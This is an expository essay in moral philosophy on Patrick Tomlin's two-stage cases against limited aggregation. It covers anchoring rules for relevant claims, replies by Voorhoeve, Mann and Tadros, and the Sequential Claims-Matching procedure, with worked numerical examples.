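# Patrick Tomlin's Two-Stage Cases Against Limited Aggregation

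## Limited aggregation and the objections Tomlin sets aside

Limited aggregation is a position in moral philosophy about whom to help when you cannot help everyone. A person's claim to our help is stronger the more they stand to lose without it and the worse off they would be. Defenders of limited aggregation hold that we may sometimes, but not always, add weaker claims together to outweigh a stronger one. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Patrick Tomlin (2017) argued that the leading version of the position leads to absurd verdicts when a group contains people whose claims differ in strength. An older and better-known objection is that the position makes our choices cyclical, but Tomlin thinks defenders have answered it.

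Tomlin begins with two cases. In Case 1, you must choose between saving one person from death and saving a larger group from paralysis. Case 2 is the same, except that each member of the larger group faces only a mild headache. Pure aggregation implies that in both cases you should let the one person die if the group is large enough. Anti-aggregation implies that you should save the one person in both cases, however large the group, because that person has the strongest claim. Limited aggregation holds that enough paralyses outweigh a death, but no number of headaches does.

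Both uniform answers, pure aggregation and anti-aggregation, are hard to accept. T. M. Scanlon's example against pure aggregation, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), concerns Jones, who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. Fallen equipment has mashed his hand and is giving him painful shocks, and you can free him only by cutting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks you should free him at once, whether a million or a hundred million people are watching. In a thesis on Scanlon and aggregation, Van Gils changes the example so that cutting the broadcast also gives each viewer a painful shock, slightly weaker than the ones Jones is getting. The number of viewers now seems to matter, but anti-aggregation still implies that you should rescue Jones.

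It is unclear how many people share the split verdict. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Alex Voorhoeve (2015) reports an online survey of 532 people, 63.9 per cent of whom thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that headaches could not. Another 31.2 per cent would save the life in both cases. The respondents were mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve grants that they were probably not typical even of philosophers. In *Vaulting Intuition*, Voorhoeve (2013) knew of only one relevant study, in which a minority held both halves of the view.

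### What makes a claim relevant

Anyone who gives the split answer has to say what separates the two cases. Scanlon tentatively suggested that a harm can be less serious than another but still serious enough to be morally "relevant" to it. We should take account of how many people face each harm if the lesser one is relevant, and otherwise prevent the graver harm regardless of numbers. On his account, total paralysis or blindness is relevant to death, but missing half an hour of exciting television is not relevant to a person's extreme pain. His moral theory, contractualism, tests principles by asking whether any single person could reasonably reject them, which leaves no obvious place for the size of a group. Scanlon wrote of an argument that would fit relevance into the theory, "I am not certain how such an argument would go".

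Tomlin calls this kind of limited aggregation the Relevance View. Frances Kamm had already defended a form of it in the 1990s. Under her Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, some gains and losses are too small to count in a decision when other people have much more at stake. Suppose you can either save one dying person, or save another dying person and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not break the tie.

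The version that most later writers discuss is Aggregate Relevant Claims, which Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, set out and defended. It has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim on you.
2. Claims compete when you cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more your help would raise the person's well-being, and the lower the level from which the rise would start.
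4. A claim is relevant when, and only when, it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. You should choose the option that satisfies the largest total of relevant claims, weighting each by its strength.

The fourth clause limits aggregation. In Case 2, each headache is compared with a death and excluded as irrelevant, so the total on that side is zero however many headaches there are. In Case 1, the paralysis claims pass the comparison and are added up under the fifth clause. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, describes an irrelevant claim as "disabled", which means that it gives no support at all, whereas an outweighed claim still counts in favour of its own side.

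### Why ignore a weak claim entirely?

Giving a headache very little weight would be easier to understand than giving it none. Kamm justifies giving it none by appealing to respect. She thinks that turning away from a dying person to attend to people with far less at stake would be disrespectful to the person left to die. In one discussion, she holds that it is disrespectful to attend to people facing paraplegia while someone else dies, but not to attend to people facing quadriplegia. Voorhoeve, by contrast, treats paraplegia as relevant to death. Tomlin avoids this dispute by speaking only of "severe impairment" and "mild impairment" and stipulating which is relevant to what.

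Voorhoeve bases his own rationale on how far people may favour themselves. Suppose you will become paraplegic unless you spend your resources on your own treatment, and a stranger will die unless you spend them on his. Saving the stranger would be admirable but not required, so you may treat yourself. If you faced only a headache, you could not permissibly let the stranger die to avoid it. Voorhoeve generalises from these two cases to a test of relevance. A claim is relevant if its holder, showing as much concern for himself as morality allows, could rank it at least level with the strongest competing claim when the two are compared one to one. We can then sympathise with his wish to press it. We can't do so in the headache case, because even with all the concern for himself that morality allows, the sufferer would have to rank the dying stranger's claim higher.

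John Halstead objects that this test looks like an ad hoc device for getting the wanted verdicts, and that it assumes what it should prove, since the headache sufferer has to give way only if we compare claims one at a time. Voorhoeve replies that he takes both one-at-a-time comparison and adding up claims to be legitimate parts of morality, and that the test shows which departures from one-at-a-time comparison are gravest. This answers the charge of circularity, but it also means the test offers little to a pure aggregationist who gives no weight to comparing claims one at a time.

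Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve all write about whom we ought to save. Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), defends a parallel view about which outcomes are better. He claims that virtually everyone would judge it worse for fifty people to suffer quadriplegia or severe psychosis than for almost any number to have a minor nosebleed. One can accept limits on aggregation for one of these questions and reject them for the other. Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, grants for the sake of argument that small benefits always add up when we rank outcomes, then asks whether it could still be wrong to let someone die in order to cure headaches. Tomlin writes mainly about whom to save, though he thinks his criticisms also apply to Temkin. The distinction between whom to save and which outcomes are better starts to matter once the choices form a cycle.

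### The cycle in Case 6

In Tomlin's Case 6, Group A is one person facing death, Group B is 10 people facing severe impairment, and Group C is 100 people facing mild impairment. He stipulates that severe impairment is relevant to death and that 10 severe impairments outweigh one death. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, and 10 mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, but mild impairment is not relevant to death.

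He assigns no weights, but it is easy to find some that fit. Let a claim against death weigh 99, a claim against severe impairment 10 and a claim against mild impairment 1.1, and let a claim be relevant if it has at least a tenth of the strength of the strongest claim competing with it. The totals of relevant claims are then:

| Groups you could save | A: 1 death | B: 10 severe | C: 100 mild | You should save |
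|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 99 | 100 | – | B |
| B or C | – | 100 | 110 | C |
| A or C | 99 | – | 0 | A |
| A, B or C | 99 | 100 | 0 | B |

In pairwise choices, severe beats death, mild beats severe, and death beats mild. This cycle seems to break transitivity, the principle that if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, then the first beats the third.

Another oddity is that you should save C if the choice is between B and C, but B if Group A is also an option. You will not save A, and adding it does not change what anyone in B or C has at stake. This appears to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option you will not take should not change your choice among the others.

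Tomlin credits versions of these criticisms to Derek Parfit, Alastair Norcross and Halstead. Parfit, as Kelleher reports, worries that when all three options are open, each is worse than some alternative, so whatever you do seems wrong. In Norcross's example, you can save one life, prevent 1,000 people from losing both arms, or prevent a million broken legs. Suppose all three are permissible and you set off to save the life. If a tree then blocks the path to the people facing broken legs, it becomes wrong to save the life, because 1,000 pairs of arms outweigh it. Critics also object that if you don't know whether you can reach the dying person, you should take the trouble to find out, even though you already know you won't save him. You need the answer to decide which of the other two groups to help.

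### The replies

The first defence is that Group A's arrival changes what would be disrespectful. It would be disrespectful to let the dying person die for the sake of people with mild impairments, but not for the sake of people with severe ones. His presence therefore rules out saving Group C but not saving Group B. Voorhoeve argues that ordinary morality already works like this. Suppose you have a spare room and could take in an asylum seeker for several months. Duty doesn't require this, and you decide to go on living alone. Then an acquaintance asks to stay, and you once promised him that he could. You may not break the promise merely to keep your privacy, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. The acquaintance's request removes the option of living alone, even though you turn him down. If you can't remember whether he wrote to ask, you ought to look for the email.

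The spare room example shows that this pattern of choice can be sensible, but we still depend on the judgments about Cases 1 and 2 to show that the dying person has a complaint if you save C and none if you save B.

Kelleher answers Norcross with the example of a Scrabble tournament. Anne has always beaten Bill, Bill has always beaten Clara, and Clara has always beaten Anne. You have promised to bet on one of them and draw Anne's name from a hat. If officials then disqualify Bill, you must switch to Clara, and the switch is not mysterious. On Voorhoeve's rule, in any case, Norcross's fallen tree makes no difference, because you should prevent the lost arms both before and after it falls.

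The defence of transitivity depends on how we describe the options. Voorhoeve argues that if relevance is a ground for choosing, a complete description of an option must include it. "Save C when its claims are relevant" and "save C when its claims are irrelevant" are therefore different options. In Case 6, the ranking from best to worst is C-when-relevant, B, A and C-when-irrelevant, which is not circular. Temkin objects that this gives up what made transitivity useful, which was that we could compare two options without the comparison depending on what else was available. Voorhoeve thinks that we need transitivity less for this convenience than to avoid situations where every option is worse than some other, and that the finer descriptions still rule these out.

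Tomlin also argues that the cycle is not a special problem for the Relevance View, because utilitarians have cycles too. Suppose a utilitarian must give some good to one of three candidates, A, B or C. Everyone else would be happiest if A got it, then B, then C, but C would be miserable at losing to A in particular. If the onlookers' happiness is 3, 2 and 1 respectively and C's misery is 5, then A beats B by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 2 to 1, but C beats A because choosing A over C yields only 3 minus 5. The utilitarian will reply that choosing A and upsetting C is a different option from choosing A over B. This reply distinguishes options by what matters morally, and a defender of relevance may do the same. The utilitarian's choice also depends on who else is a candidate. On these figures, B should get the good if all three are candidates, but A should get it if C withdraws.

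Tomlin finds the replies convincing, so his paper does not rely on intransitivity, or on the way a third option can alter the choice between two others. He does accept that the cycle is a bigger problem for Temkin. He calls denying that "better than" is transitive "a significant bullet to bite", while we had little reason to expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive across different choices.

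Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with the cyclic choices fails. Mann accepts the reply about consistency but still thinks Voorhoeve's rule gives the wrong answer when there are three options. Suppose you can save one life, prevent 1,000 serious injuries, or prevent 999 serious injuries and a million headaches. Under this rule, you should choose the last option if only one of the others is available. But when all three are available, the possible death makes the headaches irrelevant to every comparison, so you should prevent the 1,000 injuries. Mann finds it more natural to ignore the headaches when comparing them with the life but count them against the one extra injury.

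### Two groups again

The cases that motivate the Relevance View are much simpler than the decisions it is supposed to govern. Cases 1 and 2 involve only two groups. Everyone within a group has exactly the same claim, and you can save either all of one group or all of the other. The objections from Parfit, Norcross and Halstead arise from adding a third group. Tomlin keeps to two groups but lets the people within a group have claims of different strengths, which leaves it unclear which claim should set the standard of relevance. He also considers healthcare budgets that can pay for some patients of each kind, so the choice is no longer all or nothing.

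Voorhoeve had set aside groups with mixed claims for simplicity. Tomlin thinks it would be arbitrary for defenders of limited aggregation to restrict their view to uniform groups, since none of the arguments for relevance depends on everyone in a group having the same claim. Kamm's sore throat case already has a group containing a dying person and someone with a sore throat. Even patients with the same diagnosis suffer from it to different degrees, so a view restricted to uniform groups would apply to almost no cases outside philosophical examples.

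## Tomlin's two-stage cases and the anchoring problem

Tomlin usually tests the Relevance View on mixed groups by describing one choice in two versions. Stage 1 is a choice between two groups, and Stage 2 is the same choice with extra people in one or both of them. The stages are not successive decisions, so at Stage 2 you have not already saved anyone. He asks what you should do in each version, and whether the extra claims could justify any difference.

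The stipulations from Case 6 still hold, so mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. The weights are again only illustrative. A claim against death now weighs 9.95, a claim against severe impairment 1 and a claim against mild impairment 0.11, and the threshold for relevance is still a tenth. These weights are roughly the earlier ones divided by ten, but death is slightly heavier, so ten severe impairments only just outweigh it.

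### Which claim sets the standard?

To find out whether a claim counts, we compare it with another claim, which Tomlin calls the anchoring claim. In Voorhoeve's fourth clause, this is "the strongest competing claim". Case 3 shows that this phrase can mean two things. Group A contains some people facing death and some facing mild impairment, while everyone in Group B faces severe impairment. Do the mild impairments count?

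On one reading, which Tomlin calls Anchor by Competition, the strongest competing claim is the strongest claim on the other side. The people in A with mild impairments compete only with people facing severe impairment, so their claims are relevant. On the other reading, Anchor by Strength, the anchor is the strongest claim on either side. We then have to compare the mild impairments with the deaths in the same group, so the claims of people with mild impairments are irrelevant.

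The choice of rule can determine whom you should save. Suppose A contains one person facing death and one facing mild impairment, and B contains ten people facing severe impairment. B's total is 10, while A's is 10.06 under Anchor by Competition and 9.95 under Anchor by Strength.

The two rules always agree when groups are uniform, because every claim either is the strongest at stake or competes with it. Parfit and Kamm had both discussed mixed groups, but in their examples the mixed group competes with the strongest claim, so the ambiguity doesn't show up either.

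### Anchor by Competition

At Stage 1 of Case 4, Group A is one dying person and Group B is ten people facing severe impairment. B wins by 10 to 9.95, so you should save B. At Stage 2, ten people facing mild impairment join each group, and under Anchor by Competition A now wins by 11.05 to 10. The ten added to A count because they compete only with severe impairments, while the ten added to B don't count because they compete with a death. We would expect the additions to make no difference, since the two sets of ten offset each other if mild impairments count and can't affect the choice if they don't.

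This violates a principle that Tomlin calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, which holds that all claims of equal strength should get equal weight in determining which group to save. The principle forbids letting some of these claims affect the decision while ignoring the rest. It doesn't require equal outcomes, since you can help only some of the people with the same claim when both groups contain them. Tomlin points out a similar complaint from Scanlon, who objects that a principle that would not require us to save the larger of two groups facing death does not treat each person's claim "as having the same moral force".

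A weaker claim can even count when a stronger one doesn't. Suppose the ten people who join B have "mild impairment+", which is worse than mild impairment but still not relevant to death. If each of their claims weighs 0.5, they add nothing to B's total, while the ten people in A still add 0.11 each.

A defender could reply that equal claims do get equal treatment in one sense, because we test everyone's claim the same way, by comparing it with whatever opposes it. Case 5 makes this reply hard to accept. Stage 1 is the same as in Case 4. At Stage 2, one person facing mild impairment joins A, and a billion people facing mild impairment join B. Only the person who joins A counts, so A's total rises from 9.95 to 10.06 while B's stays at 10, and you should now save A.

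Tomlin presents this as a case in which the Stage 1 decision was very close, but the problem doesn't depend on how close it was. If B contained 20 people facing severe impairment, 92 mild impairments in A would be enough to overturn the result, by 20.07 to 20, and the billion in B would still not count.

Defenders explained the switch in Case 6 by appealing to respect for the dying person. Tomlin argues that this explanation fails in Case 5. At Stage 1, it wasn't disrespectful to let the dying person die to save ten people from severe impairment. It is hard to see why it would be disrespectful to let him die to save the same ten people and a billion others. The person who joined A has no complaint either, since ten people on the other side have a stronger claim than his and a billion have the same claim. The ten outweigh the dying person, and the billion outweigh the one person facing mild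 impairment, but the two losing claims win when combined. Tomlin calls this "moral alchemy". Respect might explain why the billion shouldn't count against a dying person, but it doesn't explain why a claim no stronger than theirs should tip the decision in his favour.

### Anchor by Strength

Anchor by Strength uses the same anchor for everyone, so either all claims of equal strength count or none do. In Cases 4 and 5, the mild impairments don't count on either side, and you should still save B.

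Case 7 is a problem for this rule. At Stage 1, Group A is 100 people facing mild impairment and Group B is ten people facing severe impairment, and A wins by 11 to 10. At Stage 2, a dying person joins A. The anchor is now a death, so the 100 mild impairments no longer count. A's total falls from 11 to 9.95, so under the rule you should save B.

Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew who radio their ethics adviser at Stage 1, and the adviser tells them to save Group A. They then discover that someone in Group A is dying, and press on more urgently. The adviser radios back and tells them to turn around and save Group B instead. The order of events doesn't matter, because the adviser would also have sent the crew to Group B if they had known about the dying person from the start.

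The rule violates what Tomlin calls the Principle of Addition, which says that merely adding a claim to a group cannot make that group less worthy of choice against a fixed alternative. Someone who believes in relevance can accept this principle, because it allows an extra headache to make no difference when lives are at stake. A lottery weighted by relevant claims would not avoid the problem, since the dying person's arrival would reduce Group A's chance of rescue from about 52 per cent to just under 50 per cent.

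Anchor by Competition satisfies the Principle of Addition. When someone joins a group, the claims on the other side stay the same, so everyone already in the group faces the same test as before. The newcomer can only make it harder for claims on the other side to count. Each of the two rules therefore satisfies the principle that the other violates.

Case 7 resembles Case 6, since a dying person's arrival changes which of two other sets of people you should help. But in Case 6 saving the dying person is a separate option, and you could at least say that you turn away from the mild impairments out of respect for him. In Case 7 he is in the group you turn away from, and you could have saved him along with the 100. Tomlin finds it hard to see this as respect; it looks more as if the dying person's life has negative moral value.

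Some defenders may be willing to give up the Principle of Addition, since one argument for it assumes that "ought to be chosen over" is transitive, and they already deny this, at least when we describe the options simply. According to that argument, you should choose saving the 100 and the dying person over saving the 100 alone, and saving the 100 alone over saving the ten. If the relation is transitive, you should therefore choose saving the 100 and the dying person over saving the ten.

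Without transitivity this argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true, because rejecting transitivity only means denying that such chains always hold. The Principle of Addition is also much narrower than transitivity. It applies only when one more claim, from a person who already exists, joins a group and everything else stays the same, whereas some of the main cases against transitivity involve creating extra people. Tomlin adds that someone who rejects the principle still has to defend turning the boat around, which is implausible in itself.

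### Two compromise rules

An editor of the journal that published the paper suggested a third rule to Tomlin, which he calls Anchor by Competition (Transfer). To apply it, we find the strongest claim that competes with any claim of a given strength, on either side. If claims of that given strength are too weak compared with this strongest competitor, none of them count. In Case 5, the billion mild impairments in B compete with a death, so the one in A doesn't count either, and B still wins. In Case 7, nobody in B has a mild impairment. The 100 in A therefore compete only with severe impairments, and they continue to count when the dying person joins them.

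In Case 8, both groups include mild impairments. At Stage 1, Group A is ten people facing severe impairment and one facing mild impairment, while Group B is 101 people facing mild impairment. Every claim counts, and B wins by 11.11 to 10.11. At Stage 2, a dying person joins B. The mild impairment in A now competes with a death and becomes irrelevant, and the Transfer rule then makes the 101 mild impairments in B irrelevant as well. A wins by 10 to 9.95, so adding a dying person to a group has again made that group lose. The rule also extends irrelevance only to claims of exactly the same strength, so a weaker claim may still count when a stronger one does not.

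Tomlin tries to fix both faults with a fourth rule, Anchor by Competition (Transfer 2), which transfers relevance instead. A claim counts if it is at least as strong as the weakest claim, on either side, that passes the test in Anchor by Competition. In Case 8, the mild impairments in B are relevant to the severe impairments in A, so all the mild impairments count and B keeps its lead.

Case 9 is the counterexample to this rule. At Stage 1, Group A is one dying person and Group B is a large number of people facing mild impairment (100 is enough on the weights used here). Their claims are irrelevant to the death, so you should save A. At Stage 2, one person facing mild impairment joins A. He competes only with other people facing mild impairment, so his claim counts, and therefore the 100 claims in B count too. B's claims then outweigh A's by 11 to 10.06.

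The Principle of Addition fails again, this time when a weak claim is added. Tomlin accepts that this may seem less alarming than the earlier cases, but thinks it looks bad from the dying person's point of view. You let him die to prevent mild impairments, which the Relevance View was supposed to forbid, and you do so only because his group happens to include someone with a mild impairment.

The table shows which group wins at Stage 2 under each rule, with the winning total first. In all four cases, the winner should be the same as at Stage 1.

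| | Case 5 | Case 7 | Case 8 | Case 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner at Stage 1 | B | A | B | A |
| Anchor by Competition | A, 10.06 to 10 | A, 20.95 to 10 | B, 21.06 to 10 | A, 10.06 to 0 |
| Anchor by Strength | B, 10 to 9.95 | B, 10 to 9.95 | A, 10 to 9.95 | A, 9.95 to 0 |
| Transfer | B, 10 to 9.95 | A, 20.95 to 10 | A, 10 to 9.95 | A, 9.95 to 0 |
| Transfer 2 | B, 110,000,010 to 10.06 | A, 20.95 to 10 | B, 21.06 to 10.11 | B, 11 to 10.06 |

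### Could a better rule satisfy both principles?

Tomlin considers whether anchoring can give equal claims equal consideration and also satisfy the Principle of Addition, and writes, "I fear this is impossible". If anchoring claims affect only the relevance of claims in other groups, there can be more than one anchor, and equal claims may get unequal consideration. If we insist on one anchor for all claims, someone who joins a group can raise the standard of relevance that the group's other claims must meet, and the Principle of Addition fails.

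This is a conjecture, and the two halves of the argument don't cover every rule. Transfer 2 allows several anchors but still treats equal claims alike, so Tomlin needed a separate counterexample to reject it. Some rules also limit aggregation without testing each claim against an anchor. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, suggests that we should satisfy a claim if it is much stronger than anyone's on the other side, and otherwise bring about the best outcome. If we find the best outcome by adding up all the claims, the same side wins at both stages of Cases 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and both of Tomlin's principles hold. But the limit on aggregation is then quite weak. A death would outweigh any number of mild impairments on their own, but 100 mild impairments and one severe impairment would together outweigh the death.

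Campbell Brown's *Is close enough good enough?* (2019) also addresses how to state the view precisely. It surveys formal versions of the idea that we may aggregate when, and only when, the conflicting harms are similar enough, and finds problems with several of them. One version is Voorhoeve's way of handling choices among three or more options, which Brown calls the "global approach", whereas Tomlin's ambiguity arises with only two options. Brown is more hopeful than Tomlin and proposes a new version meant to avoid the problems found in the survey. To refute Tomlin's conjecture, a version of the view would have to give each claim in a mixed group a definite status and satisfy both of his principles.

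### Could the view cover only uniform groups?

Defenders could avoid all these cases by restricting the view to uniform groups, but Tomlin considers this arbitrary. Voorhoeve makes a slightly different simplifying assumption: he considers only cases where the claims in favour of an option are either all relevant or all irrelevant. He doesn't deny that the view applies more widely, but he offers no separate account of mixed groups.

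His assumption doesn't remove the ambiguity, because we need an anchoring rule to know which cases satisfy it. At Stage 2 of Case 7, every claim is relevant under Anchor by Competition, so the case satisfies the assumption. Under Anchor by Strength, Group A contains both relevant and irrelevant claims, so it doesn't.

Requiring everyone in a group to have exactly the same claim would remove the ambiguity, but the view would then not apply to mixed groups. The lifeboat crew would know to save the 100 people facing mild impairment rather than the ten facing severe impairment. Once they learned that a dying person was with the 100, the view would give them no guidance, although the news seems only to strengthen the case for saving that group.

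In a direct reply to Tomlin, *The Relevance View*, Mann (2020) defends the view by arguing that its internal logic is sound once we clarify its core principles. Mann agrees that the view has to extend to mixed groups to have much practical use, and adopts Anchor by Competition. A defender who chooses this rule keeps the Principle of Addition, but has to explain why one mild impairment should count in Case 5 when a billion others don't.

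### What Tomlin concludes

Tomlin was willing to accept the Relevance View until he worked out these cases, and now rejects it. He doesn't claim to have refuted it, since pure aggregation and anti-aggregation also have implications that are hard to accept. But both of those views satisfy Equal Consideration for Equal Claims and the Principle of Addition, so he thinks they at least make internal sense. Under either view, adding claims to a group never has the strange effects seen in his two-stage cases.

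Tomlin finds anti-aggregation the least plausible of the remaining options, because it would have us let a billion people become paralysed to save one life. Pure aggregation can give extra weight to the claims of the worse off, but enough headaches will still outweigh a death. He therefore thinks we have to either accept pure aggregation or find another version of limited aggregation.

One possibility is to recognise several distinct values and trade them off in hard cases. Another is to keep the idea of relevance but stop asking whether a claim is relevant to the decision as a whole. Steuwer's *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* also attributes the problem to this question. Voorhoeve's rule first sorts cases into those where we may aggregate and those where we may not, and in a mixed group this means deciding at the outset which claims are relevant. Tomlin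 suggests that we could instead start with the strongest claim and ask whether there are enough claims relevant to it on the other side. If there are not, we satisfy it; otherwise, we ask the same question about the next strongest claim.

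## Replies that match claims step by step

Tomlin's closing suggestion, to start with the strongest claim and work down, resembles a rule he tries out in his second argument against the Relevance View. That argument concerns healthcare budgets. Defenders hope the view can guide healthcare spending, and Voorhoeve treats a proposed Dutch system for setting priorities as an application of his own rule. Tomlin thinks the view, as it stands, doesn't apply to most of these spending decisions.

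### Patients who only quasi-compete

On Voorhoeve's definition, claims compete when you cannot satisfy them together. In Tomlin's Case 10, a hospital trust has $1 million. Two people need life-saving operations that cost $500,000 each, and a billion people need headache pills that cost a tenth of a cent each. The trust could spend its whole budget on either group, or it could pay for one operation and half a billion pills. It can afford to treat any two patients, so no one's claim competes with anyone else's and Voorhoeve's rule doesn't apply. Tomlin says that these patients "quasi-compete", because the trust can help any two of them but not all of them.

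An obvious repair is to measure every claim against the strongest one under consideration, then satisfy the largest total of relevant claims. Tomlin says the Dutch proposal works roughly like this. His Case 11 shows a problem with the rule. One dying person is cheap to save, some people facing severe impairment are extremely expensive to treat, and a very large number of people facing mild impairment are cheap to treat. The rule excludes the mild impairments because they are irrelevant to the death. The trust therefore saves the dying person and spends the rest on severe impairments, although the same money would do far more for the people facing mild impairment. Respect for the dying person can't explain this choice, because the trust is saving him anyway.

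Tomlin's alternative divides the decision into a series of sub-competitions for the money. The decision-maker starts with the strongest claim and chooses whether to spend the money needed to satisfy it on that claim or on weaker claims that are relevant to it. If the weaker claims win, the decision-maker sets the strongest claim aside. The same comparison is then repeated for the strongest remaining claim until the money runs out. In Case 11, the dying person wins the first round, and the mild impairments, which are cheap to treat, beat the severe ones, which are expensive to treat, in the second.

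In Case 12, which is harder, the trust again has $1 million. One person needs a life-saving treatment that costs $500,000. Another 40 people face severe impairment, which costs $25,000 each to treat, and 10,000 people face mild impairment, which costs $100 each. In the first round, $500,000 would save the dying person or treat 20 severe impairments. Ten severe impairments are enough to outweigh a death, so the trust treats the 20. Treating each of the other 20 severe impairments would cost as much as treating 250 mild ones, and ten mild impairments outweigh a severe one, so the trust treats mild impairments in all the remaining rounds. In total, it treats 20 severe impairments and 5,000 mild ones, and the person who needed the life-saving treatment dies.

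It is unclear whether this shows the dying person too much respect or too little. Treating ten severe impairments would have been enough to outweigh her claim, so the trust could have stopped there and used the other $250,000 from the first round to treat another 2,500 people with mild impairments. But then claims irrelevant to hers would receive money that could have helped to save her. Tomlin asks whether respect requires that *enough* relevant claims replace the strongest one, or that *only* relevant claims do. The people he discussed this with disagreed, and he doesn't settle it.

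He also asks whether the trust must show this respect only in the round that includes the dying person's claim or in every round. This matters in Case 12 because the trust still has $500,000 after the first round, exactly what the life-saving treatment costs. It could treat the 20 severe impairments and also save her life. Instead it treats 5,000 mild impairments, which it can do only because the procedure never returns to a claim it has set aside.

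Healthcare spending decisions also differ from a rescue because they recur. One untreated minor ailment is not relevant to a death, but a lifetime of them may be. Tomlin thinks it seems better in such cases to apply the Relevance View to a whole policy or sequence of decisions than to each decision separately.

### Relevance to some claims and not others

Dealing with the strongest claim first also offers a reply to the anchoring problem, where you must save the whole of one group or the whole of the other. Victor Tadros developed a version of this reply, starting from Tomlin's cases, in *Localized Restricted Aggregation* (2019). He distinguishes two ways in which a claim can be irrelevant. On a global view, a claim that is too weak compared with its anchor plays no part in the decision. Anchor by Competition and Anchor by Strength are both global views. On the local view, which Tadros defends,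 a weak claim cannot count against a much stronger one, but it can still offset other reasons for saving the stronger claim's group.

In Case 5, for example, the billion mild impairments in Group B cannot count against the death in Group A, but on a local view they can still count against the one mild impairment in Group A. Tadros thinks that facts about which claims can count against which are morally basic, whereas Voorhoeve derives them from how far people may favour themselves.

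Local relevance doesn't yet tell us whom to save when both groups contain several kinds of claim. Van Gils and Tomlin (2020), in *Relevance Rides Again?*, propose a procedure called Sequential Claims-Matching, so Tomlin himself helped to work out this reply to his own objection. It runs as follows:

1. Find the strongest kind of claim in either group. If both groups contain claims of this kind, match them one to one and set them aside.
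2. If one group has some of these claims unmatched, look in the other group for weaker claims that are relevant to them. Unless the relevant claims outweigh the unmatched ones, save the group with the unmatched ones.
3. If the relevant claims do outweigh them, match the stronger claims with just enough of the weaker ones to balance them, and set all of these aside.
4. Find the strongest kind of claim that remains, and repeat the steps.
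5. When only one group has any claims remaining, save that group. If neither has any, you must save one of them, but there is no requirement to prefer either.

Setting claims aside is different from cancelling them. If equal claims cancelled each other, then in a case with one dying person on each side, neither person would have a claim to be saved.

With the weights used earlier (9.95 for a death, 1 for a severe impairment and 0.11 for a mild one), the procedure gives the right answer in Case 5. The strongest claim at Stage 2 is the death in A. The ten severe impairments in B are relevant to it and outweigh it, so we match them against it, which leaves 0.05 of a severe claim. The mild impairment in A is relevant to severe impairment and more than offsets this remainder, by 0.11 to 0.05. But the billion mild impairments in B outweigh what is left of it, so you should save B, as at Stage 1.

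In Case 7, we match the death in A against nearly all the weight of the ten severe impairments in B, leaving only a twentieth of one severe impairment. The 100 mild impairments in A outweighed all ten severe impairments at Stage 1, so they easily outweigh this remainder. The lifeboat crew can therefore keep going.

The procedure also picks the same winner at both stages of Cases 8 and 9. In Case 9, the decision ends at the second step, because nobody in B has a claim relevant to the death.

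### The order of matching

A strong claim may face more than one kind of weaker claim that is relevant to it, and the procedure doesn't say which to use. To see why this matters, suppose that claims fall into levels, with Level 1 the strongest. Two claims at one level exactly match one claim at the level above, and a claim is relevant to claims up to two levels above it. Now consider these groups, with weights that fit the exchange rate:

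| Level | Weight of each claim | Claims in Group A | Claims in Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 16 | – | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | – |
| 6 | 1 | – | 20 |

The Level 1 claim in A matches two of the Level 2 claims in B, which leaves one Level 2 claim in B. Either the two Level 3 claims or the four Level 4 claims in A exactly match it. If we use the Level 3 claims, A has only its Level 4 claims left, with a total weight of 16. The 20 Level 6 claims in B are relevant to these and outweigh them, so you should save B. If we use the Level 4 claims instead, A has its two Level 3 claims left. The Level 6 claims are three levels below these and cannot count against them, so you should save A.

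There are at least three ways to fill the gap. One is to match each claim with the strongest claims available on the other side, which here means using the Level 3 claims and saving B. This is consistent with the way the procedure already works downwards, but it is hard to see why people's lives should depend on that order.

Another rule is to match claims in the way that is best for the person with the strongest claim. In this case that person is in A, so we use the Level 4 claims and save A. This fits the concern for the worst off that makes people want to limit aggregation. If we extended the rule beyond cases where the procedure leaves a choice, and let this person pick any permissible set of matches, it could conflict with Equal Consideration for Equal Claims. The best arrangement for her might set some claims against people they are relevant to and equally strong claims against people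 they are not relevant to.

The remaining rule accepts that the procedure can support either group, and concludes that you may save either one, or perhaps that you should toss a coin. This avoids an arbitrary order of matching, but it treats the groups as tied only because the claims can be paired in different ways, even though Group B's total weight is 68 and Group A's is 64.

### Fractions of a claim

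In both Case 5 and Case 7, part of a severe claim was left over after matching. Such fractions will be common. Many health systems measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long people live with how healthy they are. If one person stands to lose 50 of these and three others stand to lose 20 each, it takes exactly two and a half of the weaker claims to match the stronger one.

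We then need to know whether other claims must be relevant to the whole divided claim or only to the part that is left. Suppose that two and a half claims match one claim at the level above, and that a claim is relevant to another if it has at least a tenth of its strength. Group A has one Level 1 claim and 20 Level 5 claims, and Group B has three Level 2 claims. A's Level 1 claim matches two and a half of B's claims, which leaves half a Level 2 claim in B. A Level 5 claim has about a sixteenth of the strength of a whole Level 2 claim, so it isn't relevant to the whole claim, but it has about an eighth of the strength of the remaining half. If relevance to the half is enough, the 20 Level 5 claims count and A wins; otherwise they don't count and B wins.

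The person with the Level 2 claim can complain that her claim is as serious as ever, however much of it we have matched. The people with Level 5 claims can reply that they are competing with only the unmatched half. Counting only the unmatched half seems fairer to them, but it weakens the limit on aggregation. If only a thousandth of a very serious claim is left unmatched, even a sore throat may be relevant to it and could decide who gets saved.

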